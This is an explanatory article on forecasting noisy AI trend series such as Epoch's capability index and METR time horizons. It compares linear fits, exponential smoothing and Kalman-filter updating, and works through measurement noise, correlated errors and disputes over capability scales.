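# Choosing between simple and sophisticated forecasting models for noisy AI trends

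## What AI trend data look like and what forecasters must decide

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by fitting a line or curve to past measurements and extending it into the future. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of the method across many technologies, notes that its success depends on choosing a suitable curve. Researchers use it to forecast how capable AI models will become, how much computing power their training will take and what their use will cost. The formula they fit, which gives the quantity as a function of time, is called a trend model. Choosing one is hard because many AI series are short and all of them are noisy. Some of the noise is measurement noise, which is error in the recorded value. The rest is process noise, which is real but irregular movement of the quantity around or along its trend, as when two strong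 AI models come out in one month and none in the next three.

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The research organisation Epoch AI scored it at 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one number per model. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI had earlier fitted a straight line to the scores of record-setting reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. That line rises by 14 points a year and reaches about 168 in the second week of November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174. If the trend has not changed, nine out of ten new record-setters should fall in that range. Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range, six points above the line, or about five months ahead of it.

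The forecaster must now decide whether the trend line still holds. The six extra points may be noise, in which case the next models should fall back towards the line. They may be a one-time jump, with growth continuing at the old pace from the higher level. Or growth may have sped up, in which case the gap will widen with each release. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI contributions to AI research could be speeding progress, but they call the score "just one data point".

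The line and the new point are also not quite comparable, because Epoch fitted the line to scores as of 1 September, before Astra's release and a change in the scoring method. Astra's score has also changed since then. Lee reported 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while the November newsletter listed 169. The line was near 165 when OpenAI released Astra in early September, so the lower score is close to the trend and the higher one is almost four points above it.

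Forecasters faced the same question in 2025 with a different measure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found OpenAI's o3 above the trend of the previous six years by a margin that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.006), and suggested that growth might have sped up since 2024. That suggestion rested on only six data points, according to the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, but later measurements supported it. METR (2026), the evaluation group to which Kwa and colleagues belong, put the doubling time of its measure at 196 days over the whole series and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of the difference comes from a change in test tasks, since the old tasks gave 109 days for the recent period. A single case cannot show how often a high point is followed by no change in the trend.

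The answer can also depend on which AI models an analyst includes in the series. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems improving their successors), discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic which concluded that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone are also consistent with a one-time jump and no change in the underlying rate, but he argues that Anthropic's unreleased internal models rule this out. Most forecasters outside the companies have data only on the public models.

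### The four series

Each score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates one model's general capability. Epoch AI built the index from nearly 40 benchmarks and set its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Trend fits use a frontier series, which keeps only the models that were best, or among the largest, on release. For the ECI, that leaves 23 models between March 2023 and June 2026, of which 13 are reasoning models. The other 10 are earlier or non-reasoning models, and the line fitted to them rises by only 6 points a year.

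The time horizon is METR's measure of the length of task that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then has each model attempt every task, about eight times in the original study. It fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The fit estimates β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen, and h, the horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the model succeeds half the time. METR's 320-minute horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person five hours and twenty minutes, not to how long the model runs.

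Kwa and colleagues fitted their trend to 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025. The current version uses 228 tasks instead of 170 and began with 14 re-estimated models, 11 of them state of the art. New points come slowly because each takes a lot of work. METR says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that limited capacity delays some measurements and leaves some releases out.

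Training compute has many more data points. Epoch AI has estimates of the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train each of 428 models since 2010. The series includes every model that meets Epoch's criteria for notability, from small specialised systems to the largest language models, and not only frontier models, so the spread is wide. Grok 4 and Kimi K2 came out two days apart in July 2025, but Grok 4 took more than 150 times as much compute. A model's date accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of its compute.

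The last series is the price of a fixed capability. Each point is the lowest price, on a given date, of a model that reaches a chosen score on a chosen benchmark. Providers usually quote prices in dollars per million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A new point is added only when a provider undercuts the previous lowest price, so a score that models reached only recently will have few points. Each combination of benchmark and score makes a separate series, and prices in different series can fall at different speeds.

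### Log scales, growth factors and doubling times

The smallest training run in Epoch's table took 7.6 × 10¹³ FLOP and the largest took 5 × 10²⁶, more than six trillion times as much. On a linear axis 30 centimetres tall, with Grok 4 at the top, GPT-4 would be just over one centimetre high and every model before 2022 would appear to sit at zero. A logarithmic (log) scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so a rise from 10 to 100 takes up the same space as a rise from 100 to 1,000.

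It also turns steady percentage growth into a straight line. Suppose a quantity y starts at A and multiplies by a factor g every year. Then

y = A · gᵗ, and so ln y = ln A + b·t, where b = ln g.

The slope b, the yearly growth factor g and the doubling time T express the same rate, with g = eᵇ and T = ln 2 / b. For example, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or 0.567 years, for the time horizon. This gives b = 0.693 / 0.567 = 1.22 per year and g = e¹·²² = 3.4, so the horizon grows 3.4-fold a year. For a falling price, b is negative and the halving time is ln 2 / |b|.

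Doubling times can make large differences in growth look modest. METR's three estimates of the time horizon's doubling time are 196 days for the trend from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. These correspond to growth by factors of about 3.6, 6.9 and 17 a year, so the choice of start date largely determines the forecast.

Log scales also suit the errors in these series, which tend to be proportional. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The interval extends 150 minutes below the estimate and 409 above it, but it is much closer to symmetrical when measured in ratios, at a factor of 1.9 down and 2.3 up. A method that assumes symmetrical errors therefore does less harm on a log scale.

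Unlike the other three, the ECI has an arbitrary zero point, so a score of 174 does not mean 16% more capability than a score of 150, and growth factors are meaningless for it. Epoch plots it on a linear scale and reports points per year.

### From simple to sophisticated models

The simplest way to forecast a rising series is to start from the last value and add the average past growth per period for each period ahead. That average depends only on the first and last points, whereas a fitted straight line uses all of them. Exponential smoothing forecasts from a running average whose weights shrink geometrically as the data get older. For a rising series, it needs a slope as well as a level. A line with a break lets the level or slope change permanently at some date, and a curved trend lets the slope change gradually.

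The choice matters even over one year. The table applies these forecasting models to the scores of Epoch's 13 record-setting reasoning models, plus Astra (169) and Fable 5.2 (174). The forecasts are calculated from Epoch's scores, but Epoch did not make them.

| Model | Treatment of the data | ECI forecast for 9 November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's line, left alone | Ignores the two newest points; 14.2 points a year | 182 |
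| Last value plus average growth | Starts from 174 and adds the average rise since September 2024, 17.3 points a year | 191 |
| Straight line, fitted again | Gives all 15 points equal weight; 15.9 points a year | 186 |
| Exponential smoothing | Fits a line with weights that halve for every six months of age; 18.2 points a year | 190 |
| Line with a break | Starts a new line in June 2026, from three points; 27.5 points a year | 202 |
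| Curved trend | Fits a quadratic, so the yearly rise itself keeps growing | 199 |

The lowest and highest forecasts differ by 20 points, which is well over a year of growth at the old rate. The calculations also mix scores from before and after Epoch's change of method, and they leave out Claude Fable 5.1, which Lee put at 164. Including that score would lower the smoothed, curved, broken and refitted straight-line forecasts by one to four points.

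A Bayesian model has no row of its own because its forecast depends on the prior, which is what the forecaster believed before seeing the data. The model combines the prior with the data and returns a probability distribution. That distribution will end up near the refitted straight line if the prior treats changes of slope as rare, and will put more weight on the higher figures if it treats them as common.

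A forecasting model can be sophisticated in several ways, and it may have one kind of sophistication without the others. It can have more parameters. A straight line has two, a quadratic has three, and two separate lines with an unknown break date have five. It can also use priors, or it can model the noise explicitly, which can be elaborate even when the curve is simple. For example, Epoch AI fits a straight line to its ECI scores, but to get the prediction interval it refits the line to each of 500 resampled versions of the scores and then adds the scatter of individual AI models around the line.

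Epoch recently adopted a more sophisticated method for its index, using a Bayesian model to score each AI system. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) justifies the change by its better-founded uncertainty estimates and the direct comparisons it permits. Epoch can now estimate a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. For models stronger than GPT-4, scores moved by only about one point on average. The new method helps forecasters judge how far to trust each score, but they must still decide which trend line to fit to the scores.

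Research on other technologies does not settle the choice. The 25 studies that Tsai and colleagues reviewed still relied mostly on growth curves and time-series methods. Hybrids that combine these methods with machine learning had begun to appear, but the reviewers found too little evidence to say whether they forecast better.

### The two errors

A forecaster who redraws the trend in response to random scatter raises a false alarm by reporting a trend break that did not occur. The opposite error is to miss a real break and keep extending the old trend. The harm from a missed break depends on the detection delay, which is the time between the break and its discovery.

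With few data points, reducing false alarms makes a forecaster slower to detect a real change, and vice versa. Suppose the forecaster concludes that growth has sped up whenever a new record-setting model scores above Epoch's 90% interval. If nothing has changed and the interval is right, each new record has a 5% chance of landing above it. The ECI has had about seven records a year, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. A 99% interval cuts that to about 3%, but it also raises the upper limit from roughly six points above the trend line to roughly nine, if the errors follow a bell curve. If growth really doubled, to 28 points a year, a typical new model would cross the first limit after about five months and the second after about eight.

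More data points, or more precise ones, would reduce both errors at once, because the average score of several new models varies less than a single model's score. But a series that gains seven data points a year grows slowly, so in the meantime the forecaster has to decide which error would be worse.

Epoch leans towards patience with another series, new AI computing capacity, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Bogaart and colleagues report some signs that this growth is slowing, but they note that the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) worry more about governments reacting late. They recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities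 as well as extend trends, and explicit triggers for reassessment, such as the point at which AI systems can complete multi-week software projects on their own.

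## Measuring the noise before choosing a model

Whether a score six points above a trend line is unusual depends on how far scores usually fall from the line. A forecaster can measure this before considering any elaborate model. The forecaster first chooses the scale, fits the simplest line, and measures the scatter around it. The next steps are to estimate how much of that scatter is measurement noise, and then to check for outliers and for errors that several data points share.

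A suitable scale is one on which the scatter is about the same size throughout the series. For every series here except the ECI, this is usually a log scale. On a linear scale, the newest models would dominate a fit to the time horizons, because the error in Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is larger than the horizon of any model released before 2025.

The simplest line is the least-squares line, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points. Those distances are the residuals, r, and for n points their standard deviation is

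s = √( Σr² / (n − 2) )

The divisor is n − 2 because a line fitted to the points passes closer to them than the true trend does. The result estimates σ, the standard deviation of the errors around the true trend, but the estimate is rough when there are few points. If eight points give s = 1.5, the 95% interval for σ is 1.0 to 3.3.

### From scatter to the error in the slope

The scatter limits how well the data can determine the rate of growth. Suppose each score is yᵢ = a + b·tᵢ + eᵢ, where the errors eᵢ are independent and have standard deviation σ. The least-squares slope is

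b̂ = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)·yᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average date. Substituting for yᵢ gives the true slope plus an error:

b̂ = b + Σ(tᵢ − t̄)·eᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

The variances of independent errors add, so the variance of the slope is σ² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)². Its square root is the standard error:

SE = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

If n points are evenly spaced over T years, neighbours are T/(n − 1) apart, and the sum comes to

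Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² = T²·n(n + 1) / (12(n − 1))

Eight models over one year give 8 × 9 / (12 × 7) = 0.857, whose square root is 0.926. With σ = 1.5 ECI points, the standard error is 1.5 / 0.926, or about 1.6 points a year. A measured slope of 14 points a year would then have a 95% interval from about 10 to 18, allowing for σ being estimated from eight points. That slope would be strong evidence that scores are rising, since it is almost nine times its standard error. A change in pace would be much harder to detect, since even a rise from 14 to 17 points a year is less than two standard errors.

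Doubling σ to 3 doubles the standard error to 3.2 points a year and widens the interval to between 6 and 22. A year of data would then be compatible with both half and one and a half times the old pace. The σ of 1.5 is only an illustration, and 3 may be more accurate for the ECI. Epoch's 90% prediction interval for November was 9.5 points wide, which implies a standard deviation of 2.9 if the distribution is normal, although some of that width comes from uncertainty about the trend line.

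A longer series helps more than a denser one. With σ at 1.5, sixteen models in one year would reduce the standard error from 1.6 to 1.2, and spreading them over two years would reduce it to 0.6. Going further back helps only if the same trend held throughout.

### Splitting the scatter and checking the points

Residuals combine measurement noise with process noise, which is real irregularity in when stronger models come out. If the two are independent, with standard deviations m and p, then the variance of the residuals is σ² = m² + p². Testing the same model repeatedly, or on different samples of tasks, gives an estimate of m, and subtracting m² from σ² gives p². For example, if σ is 1.5 and m is 1.0, then p = √(2.25 − 1.00) = 1.1, so even perfect benchmarks would reduce the scatter by only about a quarter. Training-compute figures have a different kind of measurement noise, since many of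 them are estimates. The split also affects how to read a new record, because a real advance may carry over to later models but a lucky test result won't.

The subtraction works only for errors that differ from one model to the next. An error common to all models moves the whole line and leaves the residuals unchanged. If a published interval includes common errors, the estimate of m based on its width will be too large, and the subtraction can give a negative variance.

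A single outlier changes the slope most when it comes at the end of the series. In the eight-point example, a final score that is six points too high adds 3.5 points a year to the slope, while the same error in the fifth score adds only 0.5. Refitting the line with each point left out in turn shows which points have such a large effect. If the last point is surprising, it is worth checking how it was measured, but deleting it would remove the only evidence of a recent change.

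Neighbouring errors may also be correlated, for instance when one company sets several records in a row. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, the true standard error of the slope in a long series is about 1.7 times what the formula gives. Such a correlation is hard to detect with eight points, because the estimate has a standard error of about 0.35, so it is safer to treat the formula's standard error as a minimum.

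### Measurement noise in METR's time horizons

METR publishes an interval with each time horizon, so its series shows how large measurement noise can be. To get the interval, METR draws a random sample of task families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at each task. It refits the success curve to the sample and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

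The table includes two estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 because METR changed its tasks in January 2026. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is as quoted in journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The figures for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview are from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
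|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, old tasks | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, new tasks | 5 h 20 min (320 min) | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min (170 to 729 min) | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 h to 66 h | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h | 6.5 |

The upper limits are so high because the suite has few long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert, and METR says that none exceeds 30 hours. The limits of 55 and 66 hours therefore come from extending a curve beyond the longest task in the suite. If a model solves most of the hardest tasks, its results set a lower bound on its ability but almost no upper bound. METR attributed the 20-hour limit for Opus 4.5 to limited data, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.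 METR has warned on its results page since May that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Precision depends more on the number of different tasks than on the number of attempts at each one, because repeated attempts at the same task mostly give the same result. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

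These errors do less harm to the slope than to any single horizon. The interval for Opus 4.5 on the new tasks spans 2.1 doublings, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.54 doublings. Eight independent measurements with that standard deviation over a year would give the slope a standard error of about 0.6 doublings a year. At METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023, the horizon grows by 2.8 doublings a year, almost five times that standard error. One of the measure's designers makes the same point in a METR note on its limitations, saying that whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly affects the trend. The designer also warns against reading anything into whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

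#### The lengths of the tasks

The interval doesn't account for error in the task lengths. METR sets the length of most tasks to the geometric mean of people's times on successful attempts. A researcher estimates the length of tasks that nobody has completed under timed conditions. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR calculated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

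This noise pushes up the highest horizons, which depend on models solving the longest tasks in the suite. A task can be among the longest because it really is long or because its recorded length is too high, so the longest tasks are, on average, shorter than recorded.

METR tried to estimate the effect with a method called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate). It added more random noise to the task lengths, refitted the horizons on 200 altered datasets at each noise level, and measured how the horizons rose as the noise increased. It then extrapolated that relationship back to zero noise. The correction for Opus 4.6 was −36%, but METR warns against relying on the exact figure. When it added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon sometimes did not change and sometimes more than doubled.

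#### What happened when METR changed its assumptions

The March note tests several other choices, mostly on Opus 4.6, which was then the model closest to the limit of the suite.

| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only tasks that are not public | 7 h 11 min |
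| Use only non-public tasks and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because giving a model credit for more solved tasks lowers its horizon by a quarter. This happens because the logistic function predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve. A flatter curve crosses the 50% mark later and the 80% mark earlier. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper and nearly doubles the 80% horizon. Other reasonable curves reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

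The drop on non-public tasks comes almost entirely from a few machine-learning research problems that Opus 4.6 solved and Opus 4.5 mostly did not. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the result just reflects how much a few tasks can matter.

METR also compared how well the curves predicted each model's results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one steepness shared by all models predicted best, even though models surely differ in steepness. Estimating a separate steepness for each model, as the published method does, added more noise than information.

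Even 5 h 20 min is within METR's published interval, and METR considers task selection a larger source of error than any of these choices. But the corrections in the table all go in the same direction, and most have their largest effect on the newest models. In a one-year series of eight points, lowering only the last horizon by 36% would reduce the slope by about 0.4 doublings a year. These choices could therefore account for part of any apparent acceleration in early 2026.

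#### The November update

METR has since changed its task suite again. On 20 November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the added tasks as more open-ended and, by METR's estimates, far longer for people to complete. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about one working week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A working week is longer than any task in the old suite, so the one-week figure depends on the added tasks and on how well METR estimated their lengths.

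### Errors that more data do not remove

Adding models makes a trend more precise only to the extent that their errors are independent. If each score's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of n scores has variance σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of 0.5, the average of any number of scores still has at least about 71% of the standard deviation of a single score.

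All the models METR tests attempt the same tasks, and their horizons depend on the same human timings. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that those timings come from a very small and biased sample of people. If the sample is too slow by some constant factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and testing more models will not reveal the error. The error would not change the slope of the trend on a log scale, because it moves every point up by the same amount.

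An error that grows with task length is more serious. METR's note on limitations argues that even this would hardly affect the long-run doubling time, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. If the longest tasks took half as long as recorded and the short ones were recorded correctly, models would have gained 12 doublings instead of 13. The note also reports a warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, that most of the longer tasks have no timings, so METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025. If the whole error fell within one year, it might reduce that year's growth from three doublings to two.

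Benchmarks' reliance on well-defined, automatically scored tasks is another source of shared error, and its size may be changing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with success rates on real work inside AI companies. He estimates the real horizon at 80% success to be about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward. The benchmark-based figures are 41 and 33 times as long. A constant gap of this size would delay forecasts by about five doublings but would not change the growth rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would mean that benchmarks also overstate the growth rate. The real-work data cover only months, and OpenAI revised its method during that time, so the size of the gap is better established than its growth.

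Tracking only the top-scoring model also biases the frontier upward. When several models are about equally capable, the one with the largest upward measurement error sets the record. With two equal models, the top score is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the measurement noise, and with five it is too high by 1.16. If the number of close competitors stays the same, this bias is constant. But if the number rises from two to five within a year, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 ECI points, the measured frontier rises by about 0.9 points on average even if capabilities don't improve.

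Changing the benchmark version can create a slope in the same way. If a new version raises all later scores by one point halfway through the eight-point series, the fitted slope rises by 1.3 points a year. Scoring every model on one version avoids this, but old models are not always available for retesting. Partly for this reason, METR left out 19 of its 33 models when it changed its tasks in January. Most of the new horizons were within the old intervals, so checking the models one at a time would not have revealed the drop in the doubling time from 109 to 89 days.

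### The dispute over the capability scale

Even perfect measurements would not settle what one point of capability means. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that statements about the speed of progress need an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal improvements, and that no measure of AI capability provides one.

The spacing between models on the ECI depends on Epoch's assumption that a model's score on any benchmark follows a logistic curve as capability rises, with only the position and steepness differing between benchmarks. On that curve, going from 27% to 50% on a typical benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and going from 27% to 88% counts as three. Another curve could fit the scores equally well and space the models differently. Lewis argues that without the assumption that all benchmarks share the same curve shape, the data determine only the order of the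 models.

Time horizons have a natural unit, but Lewis doubts that minutes measure capability. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 293 to 719 minutes (on METR's corrected figures), so measured in minutes, one version update added more than all earlier progress combined. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case exponential growth in the horizon would mean steady growth in ability. ECI scores and time horizons do track each other closely. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so steady growth of 14 points a year would correspond to a doubling every 4.3 months.

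For many forecasts, it does not matter whether the ECI's points are equal steps. The date on which the ECI reaches 190 is the same however one stretches the axis, and anyone can check the prediction. METR's note on the limitations of its own measure is similarly modest. It claims that the horizon supports an estimate of the rate of improvement on software and research tasks, but does not claim that the horizon is a universal unit of ability.

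Claims of acceleration depend more on the choice of scale, since changing the scale can turn a gradual bend into a straight line. A sharp kink is harder to explain this way, because it disappears only if the scale itself has a kink at the same level. Lewis thinks the scale may have had such a kink in 2024. Benchmarks released since then separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones, and METR's trend steepens roughly where models move from its very short tasks to longer ones. In both cases, constant progress would look faster after the switch.

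Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three separate metrics, which is a partial reply. A fourth, WeirdML V2, showed none, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. Epoch acknowledges that the three metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies have focused their training. Lewis answers that the metrics may share the same distortion, which would make their agreement weak evidence. He calls his explanation far from conclusive.

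Models that lag behind the frontier could help distinguish these explanations. If the kink is in the scale, their scores should start rising faster once they reach the level where the frontier models' scores did, whatever the date. If AI progress sped up in 2024, their scores should start rising faster at about the same time as the frontier's, but from a lower level. The comparison would be imperfect because weaker developers may also have adopted reasoning training later.

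## How smoothing and Bayesian methods respond to noise

When a new value lands above the trend, the forecaster must decide how much of the difference to carry into the next forecast. Exponential smoothing carries over a fixed share, which the forecaster chooses or fits to past data. A Bayesian model calculates the share from the sizes of the noise and the quantity's real movements. The two shares are equal in one simple case, so the choice between the methods matters only when a series departs from that case, as AI series do in several ways.

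### Three smoothing rules

Simple exponential smoothing keeps one number, the level ℓ, and updates it with each new value y:

ℓₜ = α·yₜ + (1 − α)·ℓₜ₋₁

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the forecast for every future period is the current level. Writing the error of the last forecast as eₜ = yₜ − ℓₜ₋₁ gives the same rule in a shorter form:

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + α·eₜ

Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, describes α as the fraction of the forecast error that the forecaster attributes to a real change in level rather than a one-time event. At α = 1 the forecast is the last value, and at α = 0 it never changes. In between, the newest value has weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), the next α(1 − α)², and so on. The average age of the data in the forecast is 1/α periods, and the forecast lags a steady trend by the same amount.

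Robert G. Brown devised this rule in 1944 to track submarines for the US Navy, according to Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, a review of the field. In the 1950s Charles Holt independently developed a version for series with a trend. It adds a slope b, with a smoothing weight β of its own (unrelated to the β in METR's success curve):

ℓₜ = α·yₜ + (1 − α)·(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β·(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)·bₜ₋₁

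The forecast k periods ahead is ℓₜ + k·bₜ, so growth continues at the same rate for as long as the forecast runs.

The damped trend makes the slope fade. It replaces bₜ₋₁ with φ·bₜ₋₁ in both equations, where φ is a damping factor below 1, and the forecast k periods ahead becomes

ℓₜ + (φ + φ² + … + φᵏ)·bₜ

The sum in brackets approaches φ/(1 − φ), so the forecast levels off. Forecasters usually keep φ between 0.8 and 0.98. In *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, Gardner and McKenzie show that φ can be read as a measure of how persistent the linear trend is.

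The table applies the three rules to an invented series of quarterly time horizons, measured in doublings above one hour. The first four values rise by an average of 0.7 doublings a quarter, which is METR's pace since 2023. The last value rises by 1.3, about as much as METR's corrected figures rose between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. All three rules use α = 0.5. Holt's method and the damped trend use β = 0.2 and a starting slope of 0.7, and the damped trend also uses φ = 0.9.

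| Quarter | Value | Simple: level | Holt: level, slope | Damped: level, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0.70 | 0, 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.75, 0.71 | 0.72, 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.85 | 1.38, 0.69 | 1.30, 0.58 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.48 | 2.09, 0.70 | 1.96, 0.55 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 2.44 | 3.09, 0.76 | 2.93, 0.59 |
| Forecast for quarter 6 | | 2.44 | 3.85 | 3.46 |
| Forecast for quarter 9 | | 2.44 (5.4 hours) | 6.12 (70 hours) | 4.76 (27 hours) |

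The fifth quarter shows how each update works. Simple smoothing had forecast 1.48, so the error is 1.92, and adding half of it to the forecast gives a new level of 2.44. Holt's method had forecast 2.09 + 0.70 = 2.78 (before rounding), so its error is 0.62, and adding half of that gives a level of 3.09. The level has risen by 1.00, so the new slope is 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.76. The damped trend first shrinks its slope to 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.50 and forecasts 2.46. Adding half of the 0.94 error gives a level of 2.93, a rise of 0.97, and the slope becomes 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.59.

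Simple smoothing is the wrong rule for this series. Its forecast of 5.4 hours is about half the latest value of 10.6 hours, and all its errors are positive. The other two methods differ mostly in how long they let growth continue. With φ = 0.9 per quarter, the growth rate falls by about a third each year, and the damped forecast can never pass 8.2 doublings, or about 300 hours. That ceiling is a strong assumption about AI progress, and five data points are too few to test it.

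In Holt's method, the weight on a surprise also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. An error e raises the level by α·e and the slope by αβ·e, so it raises the forecast k periods ahead by

α·(1 + βk)·e

With the weights used here, the forecast moves by 60% of the surprise for the next quarter, 90% for a year ahead and 110% for a year and a half ahead. A setting that looks cautious one step ahead can therefore overreact in a long forecast. Nau advises that β should usually be no greater than 0.1, because larger values make the method very unstable.

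The smoothed ECI forecast of 190 for November 2027 came from fitting a line with weights that halve for every six months of a score's age. In large samples, as Gardner explains, this is equivalent to Holt's method with one parameter controlling the weights for both level and slope. With seven evenly spaced records a year, each forecast error adds about 33% of its size to the level and 3% to the slope, measured per record. A score six points above the forecast would raise the level by two points and the yearly growth by about 1.4.

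### A hidden level observed with noise

These rules tell the forecaster what to do with α but not what α should be. John Muth was among the first to address this, in 1960, by asking what kind of series makes simple smoothing the best possible forecast. The answer is a series with a hidden level that drifts at random, which statisticians call the local-level model:

yₜ = μₜ + εₜ, where εₜ is normal with variance σ²ε

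μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + ηₜ, where ηₜ is normal with variance σ²η

The forecaster sees only y and wants to know μ. The term ε contains measurement noise and any real irregularity that does not last, such as one unusually weak release. The term η is process noise, which lasts because every later level includes it. The signal-to-noise ratio, q = σ²η/σ²ε, is the variance of the level's movement in one period divided by the variance of the noise in one observation.

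The Bayesian solution takes two steps per period. Before the new value arrives, the forecaster's belief about the level is a normal distribution with mean m and variance p. The new value y is a second estimate of the same level, with variance σ²ε. Bayes' rule averages the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, and the result simplifies to

new mean = m + w·(y − m), where w = p/(p + σ²ε)

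The variance of the updated belief is w·σ²ε. The level then drifts for one period, which adds σ²η, so the variance before the next value is

p′ = w·σ²ε + σ²η

Together, the two steps are the Kalman filter. Shephard (2013) writes it out for this model in *Martingale unobserved component models*. The first step has the same form as simple smoothing, but with w, which changes from period to period, in place of the fixed α.

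It soon stops changing. Each observation removes some uncertainty and each drift adds some back, until the two balance. To find the balance, divide all the variances by σ²ε and write P for p/σ²ε. The weight is then w = P/(P + 1), and the variance stays constant when

P = P/(P + 1) + q

Multiplying through by P + 1 gives P² − qP − q = 0, whose positive solution is P = (q + √(q² + 4q))/2. The balance condition also says that P = w + q, so the final weight is P − q:

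α = (−q + √(q² + 4q))/2

From then on, the Kalman filter is simple exponential smoothing. The last column of the table uses Shephard's measure of memory, which is the number of periods it takes for an observation's weight to fall to a tenth of the newest observation's.

| q | α | Periods until the weight falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 7.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 23 |

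New observations should get less weight when the data are noisier, for two reasons. First, if the noise is large compared with the drift, most of any gap between the forecast and the new value is noise, which will not recur in the next value. Second, if the level has barely moved, older observations still describe it well, so averaging many of them reduces noise without adding much error. If the level moves a lot between observations, older values are out of date, and the newest one is the best guide even though it is noisy.

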